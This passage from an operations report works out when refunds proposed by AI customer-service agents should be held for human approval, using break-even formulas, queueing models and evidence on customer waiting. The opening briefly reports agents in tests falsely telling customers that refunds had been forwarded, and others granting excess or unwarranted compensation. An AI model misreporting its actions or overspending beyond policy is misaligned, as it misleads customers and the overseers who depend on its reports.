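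These figures are not reliable as rates of wrongful payment. The test software blocked every change the agents tried to make, so no money moved, and many violations were false statements, such as telling a customer that a refund had gone to the finance team when it hadn't. Eighteen runs is also a very small sample. An agent that commits a violation in 15% of runs would have none in 18 independent runs about one time in twenty.

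Agents can also spend too much without breaking any rule. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated complaints and found that agents often offered compensation before they understood the problem. In retail complaints, Qwen3-32B gave away almost four times as much per case as Llama 3.3 70B. Spending more didn't reliably produce better service. Across all industries, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5 while giving away 15% less. If the policy allows a $40 credit, an approver who checks only the policy will approve it, even if an apology and $10 would have satisfied the customer.

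An agent that remembers past cases may get worse over time. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents with memory, includes cases where an agent treats earlier small refunds as a general rule for saving effort, or extends refunds for lost parcels to customers who signed for theirs. A firm with such an agent can't rely on a single measurement of q.

### What the firm loses when it pays

The 9% figure often appears as a dollar amount. *AI takes on return fraud as holiday returns surge* (Knutsson, 2025) reports that return fraud costs American retailers $76.5 billion a year, which is 9% of the $849.9 billion that NRF and Happy Returns expected customers to return in 2025. The calculation treats fraudulent returns as average in value, and it counts the full price as lost even when the retailer gets back something it can sell.

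The firm should find v by comparing what it has after paying with what it would have after refusing. These invented cases all involve an unwarranted $100 refund. The last column shows what the invented firm's break-even amount would be if it lost the same share of every unwarranted refund as in that case.

| Case | Loss if the firm pays | v | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer keeps the goods and falsely says they never came | $100 | 1 | $250 |
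| The same, but 30% of refused customers would win the money back through their bank | $70 | 0.7 | $357 |
| The customer returns a worn dress, which brings in $50 after cleaning, shipping and a markdown | $50 | 0.5 | $500 |
| The agent refunds $100 when the customer is owed $87.50 | $12.50 | 0.125 | $2,000 |

In the top row, the review protects the $100 sale price, even if the firm paid $60 for the missing goods. The goods are gone whatever the firm decides, so it keeps $100 if it refuses the refund and nothing if it pays. If the agent proposes a replacement instead, the firm would give up another item, so the review protects that item's $60 cost plus the cost of shipping it.

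The second row accounts for chargebacks, in which a customer asks the bank to reverse a card payment. Some customers who don't get a refund from the firm will get one this way, so refusing them saves less than it seems to. The firm may also pay a fee for each dispute, which lowers v further. The firm should count only disputes that follow a refusal here, because those started by customers tired of waiting belong in the delay cost.

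The loss a review prevents on returned goods depends on their resale value, which may be most of the original value for an unopened kettle and nothing for an opened cosmetic. Seasonal clothes lose value while they sit in a warehouse, and about half of the retailers in NRF and Happy Returns' survey take 6 to 10 days to put a returned item back on sale. If the parcel is already back at the warehouse when the approver looks at the request, the firm should leave return shipping out of the estimate, because it has paid for that whether or not the refund is approved.

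The case in the bottom row is common enough in tests to matter. In one of Devanathan and colleagues' examples, the agent relied on an outdated draft policy and paid $200 in compensation when the correct amount was $175. The loss was $25, or 12.5% of the payment. A firm that recorded this as a $200 unwarranted refund would overstate the benefit of catching it by a factor of eight. An approver should also be able to change the amount, because if they can only approve or refuse, catching the $25 error means denying the customer the $175 that the firm owes.

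### How often approvers catch unwarranted refunds

There don't seem to be any published measurements of d for refunds, or even of how often approvers overrule an agent's proposed refund. Firms can easily count their own approvals, but they can infer very little about d from the approval rate.

With a $250 threshold, the invented firm's approvers review 500 refunds a month, of which 15 are unwarranted. They refuse nine of these. If they also wrongly refuse one warranted refund in 100, they turn down about five more, for an approval rate of 97.2%. Perfect approvers would approve 97%, and someone who clicked "approve" without reading would approve 100%, less than three percentage points above the firm's rate. So a high approval rate may mean that the agent makes good proposals or that the approvers aren't paying attention.

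To measure d, the firm has to find the unwarranted refunds that approvers let through. At the invented firm, these are six of the 486 refunds approved each month, so a careful recheck of 100 approved refunds would probably find one or two. Even if the firm knew about all 15 unwarranted refunds each month, chance alone would typically move the measured catch rate by about 13 percentage points from month to month. The firm would need a year or more of data to tell a 60% catch rate from a 50% one with any confidence.

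The catch rate also depends on what the approver can see. A wrong amount or an expired return window shows up in the order record, so approvers whose screen displays that record might catch nearly all of these errors. A false claim that a lamp is broken is harder to catch, because the approver reads the same story as the agent and has little else to go on without a photo or a history of similar claims. In the DBOS sample, the email to the approver leaves out the conversation, so even an attentive approver would miss most cases where a customer talked the agent into an unjustified refund.

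This makes it risky to multiply the average catch rate by the average v. Suppose half of the invented firm's unwarranted refunds are for false claims of missing goods, where approvers catch 30% and the firm loses the full amount. The other half are overpayments, where approvers catch 90% and the firm loses only 20% of the amount. The average catch rate is 60% and the average v is 0.6, and multiplying them gives a break-even amount of $417. But approvers mostly catch the overpayments, where the firm loses less. Calculating the savings for each group and adding them gives 0.72 cents saved per dollar of refund, and a break-even amount of $625.

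### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one of the invented firm's inputs at a time and leaves the $4.50 cost of a review as it was.

| Input | Value | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|
| None changed | q = 3%, d = 60%, v = 1 | $250 |
| Unwarranted rate (q) | 1% | $750 |
| Unwarranted rate (q) | 10% | $75 |
| Catch rate (d) | 30% | $500 |
| Catch rate (d) | 10% | $1,500 |
| Share truly lost (v) | 0.5 | $500 |

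All three inputs are in the denominator, so small errors multiply. If q is 2%, d is 40% and v is 0.7, none of which would be surprising, the break-even amount is about $800, more than three times the original.

The published range for q is wide enough to support almost any threshold, but underestimating q would cost this firm over three times as much as overestimating it. Suppose the firm believes q is 10% and sets a $100 threshold, when q is really 1%. It would lose $4,185 a month on reviews, while a $1,000 threshold would have gained it $225, so the mistake costs $4,410 a month. If it instead believes q is 1% and sets a $1,000 threshold, when q is really 10%, its reviews would gain $4,275 a month. A $100 threshold would have gained $18,900, so this mistake costs $14,625 a month.

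That is a reason to start with a fairly low threshold when the firm knows little about q, the share of refunds that are unwarranted. It applies only if approvers catch a good portion of the unwarranted refunds they review. If d, the portion they catch, is 10% instead of 60%, reviewing every refund above $100 loses money even when 10% of refunds are unwarranted.

### When approvers miss more

Under the break-even formula, a firm whose approvers miss a lot should send them fewer refunds, though its first instinct may be to send more. If d falls from 60% to 30%, each review still costs $4.50 but prevents half as much loss, so reviewing a $450 refund goes from gaining $3.60 to losing $0.45. The firm should then stop reviewing refunds under $500 or improve the reviews.

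Reviewing more makes sense if the firm has promised to meet a fixed standard. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach with 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patient records. In each audit, the system answered a question, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and gave its confidence in the answer. Low-confidence audits went to a person. The researchers looked for the cheapest confidence cutoff that met a given target for the share of correct results.

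The success rate of the human reviews was assumed rather than measured, and the results depended heavily on it. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases under review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of 496 policies sent every case to a person.

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, and the firm's target is 78% accuracy. If people get 90% of reviewed cases right, the firm needs to review 40% of cases. If they get 80% right, each review adds half as much, so the firm needs to review 80% of cases. If they get less than 78% right, even reviewing every case won't reach the target.

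A refund manager can make the same mistake. Suppose the invented firm limits unwarranted refunds to 2% of the money it would otherwise refund. With a catch rate of 60%, a $100 threshold meets this standard with 1,500 reviews a month. With a catch rate of 40%, the firm would have to lower the threshold to $25 and do 6,000 reviews a month, which would cost $27,000 and prevent $7,860 of loss. A hospital may be right to accept a trade like this, because a missed kidney injury matters more than the price of a review. For most refunds, the harm is just the lost money, so it makes no sense to spend more on reviews than they save.

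Improving reviews can be worth much more than adding more of them. With a $250 threshold, raising the catch rate from 30% to 60% would prevent about $2,500 of additional loss a month, or $5 for each of the 500 reviews. If approvers' time costs $36 an hour, they could spend eight more minutes on every request and the firm would still come out slightly ahead, provided the longer wait cost it nothing. Showing approvers the conversation and the customer's past refunds would probably achieve more in less time.

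The firm can also choose more carefully which refunds to review. In Chatrath and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching a 76% target required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. A refund's dollar amount helps predict mistakes only if large refunds are more often unwarranted.

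When a policy's success rate is unknown, Chatrath and colleagues suggest calculating the lowest rate at which the policy still meets its target. For a refund review to pay for itself, its catch rate must be at least its cost divided by q·v·x, where x is the size of the refund. At the invented firm, this minimum is 10% for a $1,500 refund, 33% for a $450 refund and 100% for a $150 refund.

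## How held refunds queue for approvers

The break-even formula includes a flat $1.00 cost for the delay of each held request. The actual delay depends on how many other requests are waiting, and lowering the approval threshold increases that number.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, starts with the arrival rate, which is the number of held requests that come in per hour, and the service time, which is how long an approver takes to review each one. For a single approver, multiplying the two gives the utilization, the share of the approver's time that reviews take up. If six requests arrive in an hour and each takes five minutes to review, the approver spends 30 minutes of that hour on reviews, so utilization is 50%.

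Held refunds queue because requests bunch up and some reviews run long. If a request arrived exactly every ten minutes and each review took exactly five, none would wait. After a backlog forms, the approver needs idle time to catch up, and an average hour includes 30 idle minutes at 50% utilization but only three at 95%.

The simplest model assumes that requests arrive at random, each independently of the others, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews are quick and a few take much longer than average. With one approver, the average wait before a review begins is

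average wait = utilization / (1 − utilization) × average review time

For five-minute reviews, this gives:

| Utilization | Requests an hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 minutes |
| 75% | 9 | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 10.8 | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 11.4 | 95 minutes |

Going from 90% to 95% utilization adds only 0.6 requests an hour but more than doubles the average wait. At 100% or above, the average wait never stabilizes, and the queue keeps growing for as long as requests arrive at that rate.

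A firm can estimate the current wait without these assumptions about randomness. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where errors are expensive, uses Little's law, under which the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. If 24 requests are waiting and the approver clears 12 an hour, a new one will wait about two hours. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that holds an agent's action and returns an estimated wait, so the agent can tell the customer and continue with other tasks.

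*Flow-by-Flow* also warns that limiting each reviewer's workload doesn't limit the backlog. A firm that limits its approvers to 60 reviews a day may get more careful reviews, but if 70 requests arrive each day, the queue grows by ten a day. To stop that growth, the firm has to send fewer requests to the queue or hire more approvers.

### Waits at the invented firm

Suppose each approver at the invented firm works 160 hours a month and, for now, requests arrive only during those hours. One approver can then do 1,920 reviews a month.

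| Approval threshold | Reviews a month | Approvers | Utilization | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 500 | 1 | 26% | 2 minutes |
| $100 | 1,500 | 1 | 78% | 18 minutes |
| $50 | 3,500 | 1 | 182% | No limit |
| $50 | 3,500 | 2 | 91% | 25 minutes |
| $25 | 6,000 | 4 | 78% | 3 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from $250 to $100 triples the number of reviews but makes the average wait ten times as long. At $50, one approver would receive nearly twice as much work as they could handle.

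The rows with several approvers need a slightly longer formula. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, gives the standard one:

average wait = P / (n·μ − λ)

Here n is the number of approvers, μ is the number of reviews each can do in an hour, λ is the number of requests arriving in an hour, and P is the probability that a new request finds every approver busy. With a $50 threshold and two approvers, P is 87%. The two can do 24 reviews an hour and receive about 21.9 requests, which leaves spare capacity of 2.1 reviews an hour. Dividing 0.87 by 2.1 gives an average wait of 0.41 hours, or 25 minutes.

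One approver with a $100 threshold and four with a $25 threshold have the same utilization, but the average wait is 18 minutes with one and 3 minutes with four. With four approvers, a request waits only if all of them are busy at once, which happens less often than a single approver being busy. So a small firm needs to leave its approver more idle time than a large firm does to give customers the same wait.

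At a $250 threshold, the approver has no refunds to review about three-quarters of the time. The invented firm's labor cost of $3.00 per review holds only if the approver does other useful work in that time. If the approver finishes that work before turning to a new request, the real wait will be longer than two minutes.

Average waits also understate how much one extra review delays other requests. With a $100 threshold, one more review a month adds about 100 minutes to customers' total waiting time. The new request accounts for only 18 of those minutes, and the rest is added waiting for the requests behind it. With a $250 threshold, the same extra review adds about four minutes in total. The flat $1.00 delay cost ignores this difference, so it understates the cost of a review when approvers are already busy.

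### Nights and weekends

An AI agent takes refund requests at any hour. Suppose requests arrive evenly around the clock and the approver works from nine to five, Monday to Friday. The approver is then away for 128 of the week's 168 hours, and about three-quarters of held requests arrive during that time.

A request that arrives on a weeknight waits eight hours on average for the office to open, and one that arrives over the weekend waits 32. The average wait over the whole week, including requests that arrive during office hours, is about 15 hours.

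The requests that have piled up then wait in line behind one another. With a $250 threshold, the approver finds about 48 of them on Monday morning and clears them by early afternoon. With a $100 threshold, there are about 143, and the approver doesn't catch up until Wednesday afternoon. Including this backlog, the average wait is about 16 hours at $250 and 23 hours at $100, compared with 2 minutes and 18 minutes when requests arrived only during office hours. Fewer people ask for refunds at 4 a.m. than at noon, so a real firm's average would probably be lower, but still many times the office-hours figures.

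Changing the approver's schedule can shorten waits more than changing the threshold can. At a $250 threshold, clearing the queue at noon on Saturday and Sunday would take an approver less than three hours in total and cut the average wait from 16 hours to about 7. Adding a second approver on weekdays would make almost no difference, because most of the waiting happens while the office is closed.

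### How a few slow reviews lengthen the queue

The office-hours waits assumed a particular mix of quick and slow reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, which queueing theorists have had for decades, to study teams that check AI output. For one approver or a team that works as a single unit, it is

average wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + k) / 2 × m

where u is utilization, m is the average review time, and k measures how much review times vary. To find k, divide the variance of the review times by the square of their average. If every review takes the same time, k is 0. For the exponential distribution it is 1, which gives the simpler formula above.

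At the invented firm with a $100 threshold, open only when requests arrive, the average wait would be 9 minutes instead of 18 if every review took exactly five minutes. If 90% of reviews took two minutes and the other 10% took 32, perhaps because the approver has to phone a warehouse, the average review would still take five minutes and the labor cost would be the same. But k would be 3.24 and the average wait would rise to 38 minutes, because all the quick requests that arrive during a 32-minute review have to wait for it to end.

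If the approver can recognize the slow cases in advance, doing the quick ones first would cut the average wait from 38 minutes to 16, though the slow cases would wait 53 minutes. This is probably worthwhile when the slow cases will take a while anyway, but some of them are likely to be the largest refunds.

Bunched arrivals have a similar effect. Bartolucci and Vivo approximate it by replacing the 1 in (1 + k) with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If a bad batch of lamps caused refund requests to arrive in bursts and that measure rose from 1 to 3, the 18-minute wait at $100 would double, even if the average number of requests per hour stayed the same.

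Bartolucci and Vivo's main argument is that AI can reduce the average time people spend on a task and still make the queue longer. In their example, a task done by hand takes one hour on average, with little variation. With AI help, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the person misses and that comes back later as extra work. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but k rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

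Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, tasks done with AI wait longer than tasks done by hand. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Above 0.76, tasks done by hand wait longer, because people working by hand then have so little spare time that any time saved on a task shortens the wait considerably. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the average wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI.

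These results come from a mathematical model with invented inputs, and Bartolucci and Vivo didn't measure any real team. The effect is also smaller than it sounds, because the waits exclude the time spent on the task itself. At 0.5 tasks an hour, including that time brings the total to 93 minutes for both methods. In this example, AI never lengthens the total by much more than a minute.

The model is still useful for evaluating tools that help approvers decide faster. Suppose a firm shows approvers an AI summary of each refund request, and the average decision time drops from five minutes to three. If some of those decisions are wrong and angry customers call the same approvers, the firm should count the calls as review time, because timing only the first decision would overstate how much time the tool saves.

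### When busy approvers check less

An approver with a long queue may also start to approve requests without reading them properly. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a similar response can be reasonable. Their reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it carefully only if that chance is above a cutoff:

cutoff = θ / (κ·K)

K is the loss from a missed error, and κ is how quickly careful checking removes errors. θ is the value of the reviewer's time, measured by the delay to everything else in the queue. When the queue is busy, θ rises and so does the cutoff.

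θ and the cutoff have to be solved for together, since checking more drafts lengthens the queue, and with a longer queue each check delays more drafts. In one example, Bartolucci and Vivo keep the arrival rate the same but make risky drafts more common, which raises the cutoff from 0.106 to 0.329. A draft with a 20% chance of error would get a careful check before the change but not after it. Even though the reviewer skips more drafts, utilization rises from 50% to 62% and the average wait more than doubles.

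This is again a model result. It describes what a reviewer should do to keep total costs down, which may differ from what tired people do, and it assumes the reviewer can judge risk at a glance. The direction of the result is still worrying, because the reviewer lets more drafts through unchecked when more of them are bad. Bartolucci and Vivo note that busy periods often bring harder cases, as when angry customers all contact a company at its busiest hour.

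An approver can't officially skip a request in a refund queue, so skipping one means clicking "approve" without reviewing it. The firm's records would show a completed review, and the catch rate would fall without anyone deciding it should. If the firm has too few staff to review every refund above $100, it's better to raise the threshold openly. Approvers can then spend their time on the largest refunds, and the firm knows which refunds nobody has checked.

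### Limits that move with the backlog

A firm can adjust the dollar limit automatically as the queue changes. If a backlog at the invented firm raised the delay cost of one more held request from $1.00 to $5.50, the total cost of a review would rise to $9.00, and the break-even amount would double from $250 to $500. The software would pay refunds between $250 and $500 without review until the queue got shorter.

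*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions that OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, uses customer-service agents whose thresholds for passing cases to people can be adjusted when staffing is tight. The paper doesn't report how much the thresholds change or whether any apply to refunds.

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) work out when such a rule is optimal. In their model, tasks arrive at random and software gives each one a risk score. The firm either lets the AI handle the task and bears the expected cost of an error, or sends it to a team of human experts who never make mistakes. The firm pays a fixed fee for each review and a charge for every minute a task spends in the queue. The AI switches at random between reliable periods and periods when it makes more errors.

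The firm should send a task to an expert when

expected cost of an AI error ≥ review fee + cost of making the queue one longer

The last term grows with the backlog, so the minimum risk score for human review should rise too. The minimum should fall when the AI becomes less reliable, provided that the extra cost of errors outweighs the extra congestion the firm expects. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) proves a similar result about backlogs for experts with limited capacity: for each level of confidence in its own answer, the AI should stop handing over cases once the queue reaches a certain length.

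Wang and Rachev tested their rule in a simulation of content moderation with ten posts arriving each minute. The average cost was 58.37 with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with a threshold that responded only to the queue, and 26.05 with one that also responded to the AI's reliability. The severe error rates were 41%, 4.7% and 2.5%, respectively.

These savings seem too large to attribute to a moving threshold. With the fixed threshold, the five reviewers had an average of only 0.22 posts between them, either waiting or under review. They were almost idle, so the fixed threshold was probably far too high, and a better fixed threshold might have achieved much of the same saving. The comparison between the two moving thresholds looks more reliable. In that comparison, watching the AI's reliability reduced the cost by only about 4%, and most of the benefit was in fewer severe errors.

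In their model, no adjustment will help if a firm must review every case above some level of risk and those cases take more time than its experts have. Either the queue will keep growing or the firm will break its own rule. For instance, the invented firm can't promise to review every refund above $50 with only one approver, whatever its software does on busy days.

In *Learning When to Automate*, Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) study a firm that has to learn from experience how often its chatbot succeeds with each of several types of task, and how fast its human agent works. Every task goes to the chatbot first. The firm chooses how many resources to spend on the chatbot's attempt, and the single human agent handles the tasks the chatbot fails to resolve.

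Under Montanari and colleagues' rule, the firm multiplies the number of tasks of that type already waiting for the human by the chatbot's estimated success rate and by the cost of leaving such a task unfinished. If the result reaches a set level, the firm uses the chatbot at full strength. Otherwise, it doesn't use the chatbot. They prove that the average extra cost per task, compared with a firm that knew everything from the start, shrinks toward zero as tasks accumulate. They tested the rule only on simulated tasks.

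This rule is harder to apply to refunds than it first seems. In the model, everyone can see when the chatbot has failed, because the task stays unresolved and goes to a person. But when an AI agent pays an unwarranted refund, the customer is satisfied and the case is closed. Software that learned from closed cases would therefore rate the agent highly and let it pay more.

A backlog can also be a reason to send more cases to experts. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a frontline employee who tries to solve each customer's problem and can pass it to a more expensive expert. In a version with up to two attempts per customer and room for six people to wait, they compared every rule based on queue length. One rule passed a customer on after a failed first attempt if at least three others were waiting. It earned nearly as much as the best rule at each arrival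 rate.

In the setting Dada and colleagues study, customers queue for a frontline employee, and an expert is always available to take them. In refund approval, the queue usually forms at the approver, because an AI agent can talk to thousands of customers at once. A firm in that position has reason to hold fewer refunds when the approver's queue is half full. Dada and colleagues' rule would suit approvers who can pass difficult cases to a manager with time to spare.

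The most serious objection to a limit that rises with the backlog is that fraud may peak at the same time. After the holidays, a retailer may receive many more refund requests and also more false ones. Fraudsters can also create the backlog themselves by sending many requests. If the limit depends only on the queue, the firm would then pay out more money without review when it most needs to check.

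Wang and Rachev's second adjustment is meant for this situation. At the invented firm, a backlog that raises the cost of a review to $9.00 moves the break-even amount to $500. If the unwarranted rate doubles to 6% in the same week, the break-even amount goes back to $250. The firm should then leave its threshold alone and either accept the longer queue or find more approvers.

A firm can see its queue immediately but may not learn for weeks that fraud has doubled, so it's risky to let software raise the approval limit without a ceiling. A cautious firm could allow an increase from $250 to perhaps $400, and no increase for claims that have suddenly become more common.

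*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead recommends that organizations decide in advance how many reviews one person can sustain. When the load exceeds that limit, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or bring in more reviewers. Low-risk actions that are easy to undo can still go through automatically. This approach protects the quality of reviews without paying out more money, but it makes customers wait. It is clearly the safer choice for an agent that can move millions of dollars, but for a $300 refund with a 97% chance of being legitimate, the delay may well cost more than the mistakes.

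### When nobody answers in time

Some held requests will go unanswered whatever the limit is, so the firm has to choose whether its software refuses the refund, pays it, or keeps waiting.

Designers of AI systems disagree about what should happen when nobody answers an approval request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) finds that four of the five harnesses it tested, the programs that run AI agents and carry out their actions, wait without any time limit. It argues that software should never answer an approval request on a person's behalf, though it may send one reminder. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a technical specification for controlling agents, recommends refusing any action that nobody approves in time. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organization choose whether to end the action or keep holding it.

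Besanson's *SARC* gives the fullest argument for refusing. It requires every rule that sends an action to a person to state a reversibility window, which is how long the firm can wait before undoing the action costs more. If the average wait for an approver is longer than the window, human oversight is too slow to work, so the firm must add staff, change which actions need approval, or block those actions completely. When no approver can respond within the window, the software refuses the action.

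In Besanson's example, an AI agent places purchase orders. Any order of €50,000 or more goes to a purchasing manager, and the software refuses it if the manager doesn't decide within 600 seconds. Besanson argues that approving unanswered requests would be worse, because the approval rule would stop working whenever staff were overloaded.

Besanson lists tightening the rule as one remedy for slow approvals, but he also explains that a tighter rule sends more requests to approvers and lengthens their queue. A firm with slow refund approvals would normally need a looser rule, which means a higher dollar threshold.

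The waiting condition also depends on an average, so a firm can meet it even when many requests take longer than ten minutes. With a $250 threshold and arrivals only in office hours, the invented firm's approver would decide a request in about seven minutes on average, including the wait and the review, which is within Besanson's ten minutes. But about 23% of requests would still be undecided after ten minutes, and with a $100 threshold about 65% would be.

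Refusing those requests would be expensive. At a $250 threshold, the firm would turn down roughly 100 legitimate refunds a month. If each refusal cost it $50, as in the invented firm's base figures, it would lose about $5,000, while it gains only $2,745 from all its reviews. If requests could also arrive at night and on weekends, a firm with a ten-minute limit would refuse nearly everything that came in while the office was closed, about three-quarters of the total.

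Refusing by default makes more sense for purchase orders than for refunds. If the software refuses a purchase order, the company keeps its money and its agent can resubmit the order later. A refund is usually money the company already owes, so refusing it breaks a promise to a customer who did nothing wrong. Holding a refund also doesn't make it harder to reverse, since the company hasn't paid anything yet. The useful time limit for a refund is how long the customer can reasonably be expected to wait.

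When no approver has answered a refund request, paying it can be cheaper than refusing it. Because 3% of refunds are unwarranted, paying an unreviewed $450 request has an expected loss of $13.50. Refusing it has a 97% chance of wronging the customer, so if each wrongful refusal costs the firm $50, the expected cost is $48.50. With these figures, paying is cheaper for any refund under about $1,600. That threshold would be higher if customers react more strongly when a firm refuses them larger amounts.

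Amazon has a rule of this kind. Under its A-to-z Guarantee, which protects people who buy from independent sellers on its site, Amazon automatically grants a claim if the seller doesn't respond within 48 hours to the customer's message about a delivery problem. Because Amazon takes the money from the seller's account, the seller has a strong reason to answer. An employee who ignores a held refund usually loses nothing, so a firm that copied this rule would need to check whether approvers were letting requests time out.

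If the invented firm paid every refund left unanswered for 48 hours, refunds over $250 that arrived between Friday evening and 9 a.m. on Saturday would be paid before the approver came back on Monday. Customers who noticed could time their claims to avoid review. The firm can prevent this by counting only the hours when an approver is at work toward the 48.

For most firms, it seems best to keep the request open but not leave it with one approver. After a few working hours, the software could send a reminder, then pass the request to a second approver. If nobody has decided after a day or two, it could pay refunds up to a fixed amount and send larger ones to a manager. No request would lapse, whereas under Stripe's rules requests lapse after 14 days.

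If the firm has to close a request without a decision, it should tell the agent that no one refused the request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends a design in which stopping an agent withdraws its open requests and the software tells the model that nobody turned them down. A refund agent can then apologize and resubmit the request. Otherwise, it may tell the customer that the firm considered and rejected the claim.

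## What waiting costs the firm

A customer whose refund is held can leave the chat, contact the firm again, dispute the charge with the card issuer, or stop buying. Most research on waiting measures how many people stop waiting, but a customer who only closes the chat may cost the firm nothing. At the invented firm, most of the cost of delay comes from customers who take their next order elsewhere, and evidence on those losses is much harder to find.

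### Leaving the chat

A customer who leaves an ordinary service queue gives up on getting help, but a held refund stays in the approver's queue after the customer leaves. If the approver accepts it the next morning, the firm can still return the money and email the customer. A customer waiting for $450 also has a good reason to come back, unlike someone who called to ask about opening hours.

Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2002), in *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers*, analyze a simple model of callers who hang up. Each caller will wait only so long, and the model calls this limit the caller's patience. If patience follows an exponential distribution, then

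share who leave = average time spent waiting / average patience

In their example, 50 employees receive 48 calls a minute. Calls last one minute on average, and callers are willing to wait an average of two minutes. About 3.1% of callers hang up, and those who get through wait an average of 3.6 seconds. Each caller who hangs up shortens the queue for the people behind, so if nobody hung up, the average wait would be 20.8 seconds.

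Refund approvers get no such relief, since they still have to review a request after the customer has left the chat. The model also assumes that people who hang up never call back, which is unrealistic for customers waiting for their own money.

The most useful field evidence on chat is *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025), which studied 332,978 conversations from May 2017 at an American telecommunications company where people, not bots, answered every chat. While waiting, 5.1% of customers closed the chat. Another 12.6% left without closing it, and the company's records didn't distinguish them from customers who had received help. To find them, the researchers labeled 650 conversations by hand and trained software to classify the rest. In total, 17.7% of customers left while waiting, more than three times the share the company knew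 about.

Castellanos and colleagues estimate average patience at 81 minutes. The average wait was 8.3 minutes, so the formula above predicts that only about 10% of customers would leave. The patience estimate and the count of departures come from different methods, which may explain part of the gap, but the formula is only a rough guide.

If the invented firm's customers have an average patience of 81 minutes, the exponential model predicts that about 2% would leave the chat during office hours with a $250 threshold and about 17% with a $100 threshold. Nearly all would leave overnight. The firm can't tell from these figures how many customers it has lost.

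Survey evidence suggests that customers are much less patient than the telecom data indicate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers. Of these, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more. The question was hypothetical and the survey came from a business, so the telecom data deserve more weight.

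Telephone data are even less useful for understanding long waits. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026) reports that fewer than 3% of calls to a large American bank ended with the caller hanging up, but it uses an archive dated 2002 and focuses on calls with waits under 15 minutes.

Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2013), in *Data-Stories about (Im)Patient Customers in Tele-Queues*, exclude people who leave after service has started, which they regard as unsuccessful service. A customer with a held refund has already talked to the AI agent, so by this definition service has started and the customer would not be counted if they left.

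Mandelbaum and Zeltyn found that callers to a small Israeli call center were more likely to hang up just after an automatic announcement. That's bad for a firm that wants callers to stay on the line, but the same effect could be useful in a refund chat, where a message promising an email by noon tomorrow might persuade the customer to stop waiting and do something else.

### Contacting the firm again

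A customer who closes the chat will often return to ask where the money is. In *RehearsalBench*, a simulation of bank call centers, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) distinguish callers who hang up and try again from those who don't. They estimate repeat contact from old bank records by counting people who call again within 24 hours. That window would miss a customer who asks for a refund on Friday evening and checks on Monday morning, so it makes more sense for a refund manager to count every contact until the refund arrives.

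Siddiqui and Perera also asked language models to forecast the effects of changes at the simulated banks. The models predicted that an AI voice agent would raise the rate of repeat contacts by about half a percentage point, roughly five times the 0.10 points in the simulation. The simulation also rests on assumptions, so the models might be closer to the truth than this comparison suggests. Still, a manager shouldn't treat an AI model's forecast of how many customers will contact the firm again as data.

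When a customer contacts the firm again about a request, an AI agent can check its status cheaply, but a question that goes to the approver costs more because it also lengthens the queue. The firm can make repeat contacts less annoying by keeping the customer's explanation with the request. Dada and colleagues cite survey data in which customers preferred a transfer that passed on their details, even when it meant a longer wait.

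### Disputing the charge

A customer who gets tired of waiting can ask the card issuer to reverse the original payment. The firm may then have to pay a dispute fee, and an employee has to respond. The queue studies don't track these disputes, so they can't show how often slow refunds cause them. The firm can look up the fee in its contract with its payment processor and count its own disputes.

Suppose 1% of customers who wait overnight file a dispute, and each dispute costs the firm $25 in fees and staff time. Disputes would then add only $0.25 to the delay cost of a held request and about $14 to the break-even amount.

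Paying twice could be more expensive. If an approver accepts a $450 refund after the customer has disputed the charge, both the firm and the bank may refund the customer. If this happened in half of those disputes and the firm never recovered the second payment, each held request for $450 would cost another $2.25 on average. So the firm's software should check for a dispute before it releases an approved refund.

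The invented firm's delay cost excludes disputes because few customers are likely to call their bank after waiting one night for a refund. Disputes matter more when a request sits unanswered for weeks.

### Not buying again

A customer can wait for a refund without complaining, receive the full amount and never order again. The firm sees only a closed case. Vendors' churn figures may be a reason to investigate this, but they aren't a good basis for a threshold, especially if they come from asking people what they would do.

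Customer ratings are a doubtful substitute. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba and attributes the lower ratings for chats that an AI handled alone to its communication style rather than to a failure to solve problems.

A firm could measure how waiting affects repeat purchases by immediately paying a random half of the refund requests it would normally hold, then comparing how many customers in each group buy again. Suppose 40% of customers normally buy again within six months. The invented firm, which holds 500 requests a month with a $250 threshold, could detect a drop of six percentage points with about four months of requests, plus six months to see who buys again. Detecting a drop of one point would take more than 12 years of requests.

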